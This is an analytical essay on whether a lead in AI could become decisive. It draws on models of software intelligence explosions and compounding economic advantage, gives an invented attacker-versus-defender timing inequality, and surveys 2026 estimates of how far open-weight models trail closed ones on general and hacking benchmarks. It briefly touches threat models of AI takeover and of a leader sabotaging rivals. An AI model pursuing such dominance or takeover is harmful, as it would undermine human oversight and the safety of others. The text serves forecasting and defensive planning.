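AI that does AI research could improve its own software much faster than anyone could build new chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates what would happen after AI automated this research. The simulation holds computing power constant, including the computing power used for experiments. Research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software, because better software means more and better AI researchers.

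Progress then accelerates as long as each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding the next one slows it down. Davidson and Houlden thought there was about a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. In their model, the acceleration eventually stops.

If three years of progress happened at a steady pace in one year, a six-month lag would equal a year and a half of progress at the old rate. If the pace varied, the same lag would equal more when progress was fastest. Once the leader's progress slowed, a follower with similar chips would have its own burst of rapid progress and close most of the gap. The leader would keep an advantage only if it had used the time to do something the follower could not overcome by improving its software, such as sabotaging the follower's project, or buying most of the world's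 chips and building many robots.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considered robots, imagining a company with a temporary monopoly on frontier AI that acquires $1 trillion of machinery and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about one year soon after AGI, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that much faster doubling was more plausible if it started from the AI available after a software explosion.

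### Can a temporary lead become a permanent one?

For countries, Davidson starts from the same mathematics of accelerating growth. Today economies grow roughly exponentially, so a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. If AI can do all work, including physical work, a country can invest its output in more AI labour, which produces more output to invest. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

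*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* is the same for everyone. Take two economies of sizes 2 and 1, and set *k* at 0.05 a year. After eight years the larger is six times the size of the smaller, and after nine years it is eleven times the size. The smaller economy is exactly ten years behind from beginning to end.

This treats each country as if it were alone. If countries trade, the bloc with the larger combined economy grows faster, so a country with a quarter of the world's output could not outgrow the rest unless it first raised its share above half. Davidson thinks the United States might do this through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. Breaking off trade would be expensive, because no country can make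 advanced chips alone, but he thinks a country might accept somewhat slower growth for lasting dominance.

Davidson is less sure about the spread of technology. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and an AI leader would have strong reasons to help them do it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by, for example, instructing German workers in how to use German factories to build better robots. Germany would then have those robots. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

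A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* was more confident about the leader's chances, partly because AIs in a data centre would leak fewer secrets than an industry full of people. It argued that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo on it. According to the reply, a lead of years would definitely be enough, and a lead of months might be.

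Even a country that had outgrown the rest of the world might not stay ahead, because it would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others would then catch up. Davidson argues that it could use its temporary lead to take resources that cannot be copied. For example, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that took control of the rest would be very hard to overtake.

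RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* has the most detailed model of how leads compound. Its author, Tobias Sytsma, follows a leading and a following bloc of countries over twenty years. He tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology (*x*), in how widely they use AI (*z*), and in hardware (*h*). With the notation slightly simplified, the gaps change at these rates:

- quality: φ + *ax* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
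- use of AI: ξ + *bz* + ρ*x* − τ × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if it does)
- hardware: ψ + *ch* + μ*y*

Here φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's initial advantages, which fade after 3 to 24 months. *y* is the income gap, and μ is how strongly higher income turns into more hardware. β is how much a bloc learns from using AI, and ρ is how much its use of AI rises as the technology improves. τ is how much a hardware shortage holds back deployment. A negative *a*, *b* or *c* means the gap tends to close by itself, for instance because the follower copies the leader. A positive *a* means better AI helps the leader improve its AI, so the lead in quality is self-reinforcing.

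When there is plenty of hardware, the gaps close only if *a* + *b* is negative and *ab* is greater than βρ. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *b* are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The follower catches up because *ab* is 0.0625 and βρ is only 0.005. In another example, *a* and *b* are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, so *ab* is 0.04 and βρ is 0.81. The lead then grows even though the follower is good at copying, because the leader learns how to make better AI by using AI widely, and then uses the better AI even more widely.

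Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. He counted how often the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years.

| Length of the leader's initial advantage | Hundredfold gap, if investment adjusts quickly | Hundredfold gap, if it adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
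| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

An initial advantage that lasts eight times as long makes an extreme outcome more likely, but less than eight times as likely. The gap closes in 20 to 24% of runs whatever the length of the advantage. The strength of the feedback matters more than that length. An initial advantage here is a period in which the leader improves faster for reasons outside the model, not a lag, so the three-month row does not mean that a three-month lag is decisive 46% of the time.

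The percentages also depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so he assumed in five-eighths of the runs that the leader's technology feeds its own growth. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive *a*. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached that gap without a positive *a*, nearly all of them because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware. To set the upper limit for *a*, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up would survive copying by the follower. Much of Kokotajlo and Davidson's uncertainty was about how much would survive.

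Sytsma's equations also keep the follower's rate of catching up constant, however far behind it is. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the leader's advantage would level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit. The model has no alliances or third parties, and it measures income, not military power.

Even when leads compound in this model, they take years to become extreme. According to RAND's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years when the leader's technology sped up its own progress, though some runs took only three. Without that feedback, the median was 14.5 years. A follower therefore has some time to respond, but responding is much less effective when the feedback is present. Sytsma tested a package of strong measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, starting when the leader's income was five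 times the follower's. The package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without the feedback and 12% of cases with it.

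## How can the required lead be worked out for a given technology?

The leader has to build its weapon and use it, while the defender has to catch up, develop a countermeasure and deploy it. Whether the technology is decisive depends largely on who finishes first. The inequality below summarizes the arguments so far. It is not a published result, and the numbers in the worked cases are invented.

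### Two timetables

Start counting on the day the leader's AI first becomes able to design the technology. From then on, the leader needs:

- *B* months to build the technology at scale
- *U* months to finish using it, so that no opponent can still fight back

The defender needs:

- *L* months to get comparable AI, which is the lag
- *C* months to devise a countermeasure with that AI
- *R* months to roll the countermeasure out

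The attack is over in month *B* + *U*, and the defence is in place in month *L* + *C* + *R*. The technology can be decisive only if

*B* + *U* < *L* + *C* + *R*,

which means that the lag has to be longer than

*B* + *U* − *C* − *R*.

This is the required lead.

Suppose the technology is a new kind of armed drone. The leader needs 24 months to build enough of them and 6 months to win with them. Once the defender has comparable AI, it needs 3 months to design an interceptor and 12 months to install it widely. The required lead is 24 + 6 − 3 − 12 = 15 months. If the leader is 18 months ahead, it wins in month 30, and the interceptors are ready in month 33. If it is 6 months ahead, the interceptors are ready in month 21, before the leader has finished building its drones.

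AI could shorten any of these times, and the required lead depends on which ones.

| What becomes twice as fast | *B* | *U* | *C* | *R* | Required lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 15 months |
| Everything | 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 months |
| Only the leader's building | 12 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 3 months |
| Only the defender's design work | 24 | 6 | 1.5 | 12 | 16.5 months |
| Only the defender's rollout | 24 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 21 months |

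If everything becomes twice as fast, the required lead halves, as it does when Kokotajlo divides thirty years by the speed-up. But an uneven speed-up can matter more. In this example, a leader with faster factories needs a lead of only 3 months. Faster design work hardly helps the defender, because design wasn't what was delaying it.

History is an uncertain guide to *B* and *R*. Earlier general-purpose technologies often took a long time to come into wide use after they were invented, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns decision-makers not to assume AI will take as long.

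### When equal AI would still be too late

Suppose the technology is a program that breaks into most of the world's computers. The attacker needs two weeks to write it and two weeks to use it. The defender can write a fix in two weeks but needs six months to get it onto most machines, though real organisations patch at very different speeds. The required lead is the attacker's total time minus the defender's, or (0.5 + 0.5) − (0.5 + 6) = −5.5 months. A defender with equally good AI would therefore be five and a half months late, and would have to be that far ahead of the attacker to be in time.

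This result depends on what counts as finishing. Two weeks might be enough to shut down an opponent's computers, but probably not to defeat the people who own them. Davidson's point that a takeover would take years also applies here. If the leader needed 12 months to turn the break-in into control of its opponents, the required lead would be 0.5 + 12 − 0.5 − 6 = 6 months.

A late defence also need not mean total defeat, because fixes reach machines gradually and some arrive in time. If installation goes at a steady pace, a defender with equal AI will have protected about 8% of its machines when the attack ends. These could include the machines in power stations and hospitals if the defender started with those. Some other machines will be offline or running software that the attack does not affect.

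Societies can also limit the damage from an attack that gets through. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways of adapting to a dangerous AI capability that people already have. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence prevents that use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the later effects of that harm. The paper's remedies for attacks on infrastructure include backup power for hospitals and practised plans for restarting the electricity grid. *R* measures only how long the defence takes, so a society with good remedies may survive an attack that, by the inequality, comes before the defence is ready.

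*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar timing condition, comparing the interval between important changes in AI with the time needed to respond to each one. It notes that a slow response does not by itself show that safeguards are inadequate, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. Meeting the timing condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a technology to be decisive. The attack must also be strong enough to defeat opponents who have no specific defence against it but may still have armies and nuclear missiles.

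### Seeing the weapon coming

The calculation so far assumes that the defender waits for comparable AI before starting work, but it could start earlier if it knew what was coming. Suppose it spots the drone factories by satellite in month 6, and its weaker AI can design an interceptor in 6 months instead of 3. The interceptors are then in place in month 6 + 6 + 12 = 24, six months before the leader could win, however long the lag is. A defender would be much less likely to spot two weeks of programming in a data centre.

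The inequality omits the time a society takes to decide that a risk is real, which can be longer than all the other steps in responding. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which a society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it works. *C* and *R* cover choosing a response and carrying it out, but not assessing the risk. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

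Some defences are worth preparing before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will be. In biology, these include stockpiles of protective equipment, antivirals that work against many viruses, and spare vaccine-making capacity. If similar preparations cut the rollout of interceptors from 12 months to 2, the required lead would rise from 15 months to 25. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, prepared in this way when they paid for work to harden infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws.

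Other defences take so long to build that a defender has to start very early. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, part of the American nuclear deterrent, which shipbuilders formally began in 2020 and are due to finish in 2031. If the only defence against the leader's drones took eleven years to build, a defender with equal AI would be 105 months late.

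### Easier and harder countermeasures

The inequality also assumes that any AI that can design the weapon can also design the countermeasure. If the defender's AI cannot design the countermeasure until *E* months after it reaches the leader's original level, the required lead falls by *E* months. With *E* at 5, a lead of 10 months would be enough for the drones. If the defender's AI could design the countermeasure 5 months before reaching that level, *E* is −5 and the leader needs 20 months. Disconnecting a computer from the internet is a countermeasure that needs no AI, though the owner may lose a lot by doing it.

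Countermeasures may be harder to find in biology. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) suggest in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. If no countermeasure exists at any level of AI, *C* is infinite and the length of the lead doesn't matter.

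A published estimate of the lag between AI models may also measure the wrong skill. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that one model can replace another for finding software flaws but not for installing the fixes. A defender might match the leader at designing weapons but lag far behind in the skill it needs for defence, or the reverse.

### Theft and lost access

A defender can get comparable AI without developing it. Commey lists theft, leaks, foreign releases, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The lag is the time until one of these routes or the defender's own development succeeds. In his model, each route succeeds at a constant average rate, and the rates add. If independent development would take 12 months on average and theft would also take 12, the expected lag is 6 months.

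Suppose the leader in the drone case is 18 months ahead, which is enough to make its drones decisive. If the defender steals the leader's AI in month 6, it can have interceptors in place by month 21, nine months before the leader could win. In the software case, even an immediate theft would leave the defender five and a half months late, because installing the fix is the slow part.

A country that rents the leader's model has no lag, but if it loses access, its lag becomes that of the best model it can still get. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats access to frontier AI as part of a country's cyber defence because another state's export decision could end that access.

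A defender also doesn't benefit from AI that it has but does not use. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders earlier access to AI, defenders often adopt new security tools later than attackers do, partly because of distrust and regulation. The lag should therefore be measured until the defender starts using comparable AI.

### Several weapons at once

A leader with thousands of AI researchers might invent ten weapons instead of one. If the defender has a 90% chance of countering each in time, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 35% chance of countering all ten.

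The defender may also have to roll out several countermeasures one after another with the same workers and factories. If there are three new weapons and each countermeasure takes 12 months, the last one is in place 36 months after work starts, and the required lead falls from 15 months to −9. But if the leader has factories for only one weapon at a time, the third weapon will not be ready until month 72. Using several weapons at once is therefore easier with software than with drones.

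### When the attacker is the one behind

Much of the published work on lags concerns the opposite situation, in which defenders can use the best AI and criminals or terrorists have something weaker. The lag then gives defenders time to prepare. If both clocks start when a frontier model first gains a dangerous capability, the defence is in place after *C* + *R* months, and the attack is over after *L* + *B* + *U*. The defenders are in time if

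*L* > *C* + *R* − *B* − *U*.

For the software attack, that is 5.5 months.

Pilz and colleagues explain why attackers catch up. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to any given level, so more people can afford to do it (the access effect). They also let everyone train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). As a result, the biggest spender reaches a new capability first, and by the time smaller companies and eventually individuals reach it, the biggest spender has a better model.

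The cost of reaching a given AI capability can fall very fast. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing power needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the same capability about 22 months later, and one with a hundredth about 43 months later. These estimates use old figures for one task and assume that all developers get the improvements at the same time and keep their spending constant. A leader that spends more each year or keeps its algorithms secret can stay further ahead, while a follower that steals a model needs much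 less time.

The leader's advantage may also run out. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so there is little left to improve, and others can catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect that when little improvement is left, a well-funded defender's main remaining advantage will be that it can run more copies of its AI, or run them faster. Whether that is enough to defend against the leader depends on how strongly the technology favours attack.

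They use "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. Developers may not notice straight away what a new model can do, so some of this period can pass before anyone starts work on a defence.

Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available to prepare an adaptation buffer. It begins when experts can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. If experts foresaw the software attack three months before a frontier model could carry it out, and defenders used those months well, defenders would need a lag of only 2.5 months between that model and wide availability.

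Toner thinks society could lengthen the buffer by forecasting capabilities earlier and temporarily delaying their spread. She thinks trying to stop the spread forever would fail, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Much of the preparation she suggests, such as training critical infrastructure operators and planning how to recover from a major attack, does not need advanced AI. Even so, she is pessimistic about how society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years alongside economic and political turmoil.

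She also says that her argument does not cover AI takeover or the race at the frontier. If the leader attacks, the lag gives defenders no head start, because the attacker has the capability first. The only part of the buffer they keep is any warning they had before the leader's AI could design the weapon.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also treats the lag as preparation time in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It found that recent open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on its tests of hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In the invented software case, seven months would be long enough to install the fix, but four would not.

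These sums treat every time as known in advance. Commey works out the chance of success when they are uncertain. He considers a developer that gives a new model to selected defenders some time before releasing it to everyone. This helps only if the defenders deploy their protection before the public release, and before sophisticated attackers get something equivalent elsewhere. If defenders deploy at an average rate of *μ* a year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of *λ* a year, and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

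*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

If deployment takes two years on average and attackers need only three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time. Even a permanent head start would succeed no more than one time in nine, because the attackers usually finish before deployment is complete. If deployment takes about five months and attackers need about thirteen, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time.

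Releasing an open-weight model ends the head start, but it also gives the model to defenders who could not otherwise get one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that whether this reduces the risk depends on how quickly and widely defenders can adapt. They say the same model could be too dangerous to release in one society but acceptable in a better-prepared one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for preparing now, while the threats from open-weight models are still fairly limited.

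### More AI on both sides

A timetable shows whether the defence is late, but not how much an attacker can do before it arrives. That amount may change as AI gives both sides more to fight with. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that in some kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One of their models concerns software flaws. A system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, and each searches at random. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed, so on average it has

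*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more to use, until both sides are finding nearly all the flaws and the defender has missed hardly any that the attacker knows. Similar AI tools might also tend to find the same flaws, in which case more searching would start to help the defender sooner. But the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, or it will never get near the bottom of the table.

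This model leaves out the time needed to install fixes. Suppose the leader's AI has found 80 of the 100 flaws and the defender's slightly weaker AI has found 70. If the defender could fix all 70 immediately, the leader would have 24 usable flaws on average. If only 30 of the fixes are in place, the leader has 56. A longer lag in AI and a slower rollout of fixes harm the defender in the same way here, because both leave it with protection based on what AI could find months ago.

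Ground invasions follow a similar pattern. In a simple example, a front has ten places to attack, and one unit is the most troops that can usefully fight in one place. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a place to break through, and only the troops beyond that number get through. If each side has two units, the defender has to spread them across all ten places while the attacker concentrates on two, and 1.2 units break through. With four units each, only 0.8 break through, and with five each, none do.

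Missiles seem to be different, because the share that gets through stays the same when both sides scale up. If every incoming missile faces one interceptor that hits it 80% of the time, then on average 2 out of 10 missiles get through, or 20 out of 100. To benefit from larger numbers, the defender would have to fill the sky with interceptors so densely that nothing could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They consider it plausible but far from certain that a large enough swarm of defensive drones could do it, since drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn.

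## How far behind the leader are other AI systems?

In 2026, most published estimates put the best open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The leading American developers were closer together, with gaps of about one to four months of progress in the autumn. These lags are all much shorter than the 15 months that the leader needed in the drone example. But some are longer and some shorter than the 5.5 months that defenders needed in the software example to prepare for an attacker with weaker AI, so it matters how people estimate them.

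### Turning scores into months

Testers measure a lag by giving many models the same tests, scoring each one, and counting the months since the leader first reached the follower's current score.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, had scored 153.5, so closed models had passed Kimi K2.6's level at least five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, scored 157.7, so the capability gap was about six points.

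Epoch AI repeats this comparison for every day of a period and averages the results. For its May 2026 estimate, it took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better. The scores are uncertain (Kimi K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159), so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule the average lag was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

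### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, over almost three years. The May 2026 estimate of four months and 8 points covered only five months of data, so the extra month is weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, published an estimate twice as long in the same month. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the best American models. In CAISI's tests on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

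CAISI combined the results with a statistical method developed for exams. If students answer questions of different difficulty, an examiner can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of solving the task is

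1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

The odds of solving it, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are then e^(*θ* − *δ*). When two models try the same task, *δ* cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds are about 12 times lower (3^(460/200) ≈ 12). How much this lowers its chance of success depends on how hard the task is.

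| GPT-5.5's chance of solving a task | DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance |
|---|---|
| 99% | 89% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% |

The two models look similar on easy tasks and very different on hard ones. In CAISI's tests, both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%.

The capability gap also depends on which closed model is the newest. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, scored 999 on the same scale, 199 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. That gap makes DeepSeek's odds three times lower, instead of 12 times lower.

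Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put another Chinese open-weight model closer to the leaders. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was about six months behind at release.

Moonshot followed in July with a much larger model, Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for it on Epoch AI's scale. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

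These figures all measure past lags, but scaling01 also estimated how long the followers will need to catch up. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 put at about 161 points. If Chinese models kept improving along their past trend, they would reach 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. Extending the faster recent trend of either Moonshot or Z.ai alone gave a lag of just under nine months.

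So a follower that is five months behind by the usual measure might need nine to eleven months to catch up. The *L* in the required-lead inequality is this longer, forward-looking figure. It is much less certain because it comes from extending trend lines through a few releases.

### Hacking ability

AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months for hacking comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Each model got five attempts per task, with a limit on how much text it could process in each attempt. On these tasks GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

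The other kind is a simulated computer network that the model has to break into step by step. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro had been five months behind on the short tasks, but on this network it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

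This suggests that open-weight models are further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer of them. The results also do not show whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, which put it four months behind. But closed models had become much better at hacking since Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, which tests building working attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. AISI noted that it could not predict from its own four-month figure whether open-weight models would match that improvement as quickly.

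In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs inside web pages (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The most serious result an attacker can achieve with such a flaw is to run any code they like on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 on average.

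Kimi K3's zero makes it look weaker than it was, because ExploitBench also gives credit for earlier stages of an attack, such as crashing the program or reading its memory. With that credit included, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

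The institutes did not estimate a lag from these results. Their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 was based only on ExploitBench, so it was less certain than the scores of other models.

Within a month of this test, another open-weight model had narrowed the gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. This is more than twice the score of GLM-5.2, which was two months older, and close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. If the figures are comparable, Z.ai nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench about four months after Anthropic announced it.

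Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic came to a similar view in September, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about open-weight ones. But GLM-5.3 also did well in outside tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular gave the model thirteen long attack scenarios. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading models.

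Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index made up of hacking tests. The scores are in Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*:

| Model | Released | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
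| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 171 |

Closed models passed GLM-5.3's level between March and April, six to seven months before Barry's comparison in October. But GLM-5.3 was announced in August, and counting back from then, as AISI does when it compares release dates, gives a lag of roughly four to five months. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two institutes is therefore about whether to measure the lag from the model's announcement or from the date of the comparison.

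Between releases, a follower's lag grows by a month every month because its best public model stays the same. The lag drops when a better model comes out, so estimates made on the day of a follower's release measure the lag at its shortest. A defender who has to rely on open-weight models all year will be further behind than that on average.

In October, GLM-5.3 was also still five points below Mythos Preview on this index, so the forward-looking lag was already more than six months and still growing. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

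Lyptus Research measured the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete, much as METR does for other tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models were 5.7 months behind the leader on a set of 291 tasks. Since 2024 this length had also doubled every 5.7 months, so the open models could complete tasks about half as long as the leader could.

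### Why the estimates differ

The estimates range from three months to eight.

| Published | Source | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | Best available, 2023–2025 | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | Best available, January–May | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
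| July 2026 | scaling01 | General | Kimi K3 | 4–5 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for tests whose questions are public. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched closed models that were two months old. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public, found a lag of eight months. Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

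An analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern more widely. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Recent lags were about 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and about 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

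Training for the test may not explain all of this difference. The public and private benchmarks also test different things, and all the benchmarks the analysis classed as reasoning tests were private. Private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled, and it still found lags of eight and six months, respectively. The private results are probably the better guide, because a defender's real problems will not be on any public test.

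Which skills are tested matters at least as much. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. scaling01 points out that 24 of those 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and that none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Tests of agents and short coding tasks make up 58% of that index. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

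Even within hacking, the lag depends on the skill. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but far lower at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%). A defender mainly needs to find flaws and fix them, so GLM-5.3 may be closer to the leader in defence than in attack. Outside security, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

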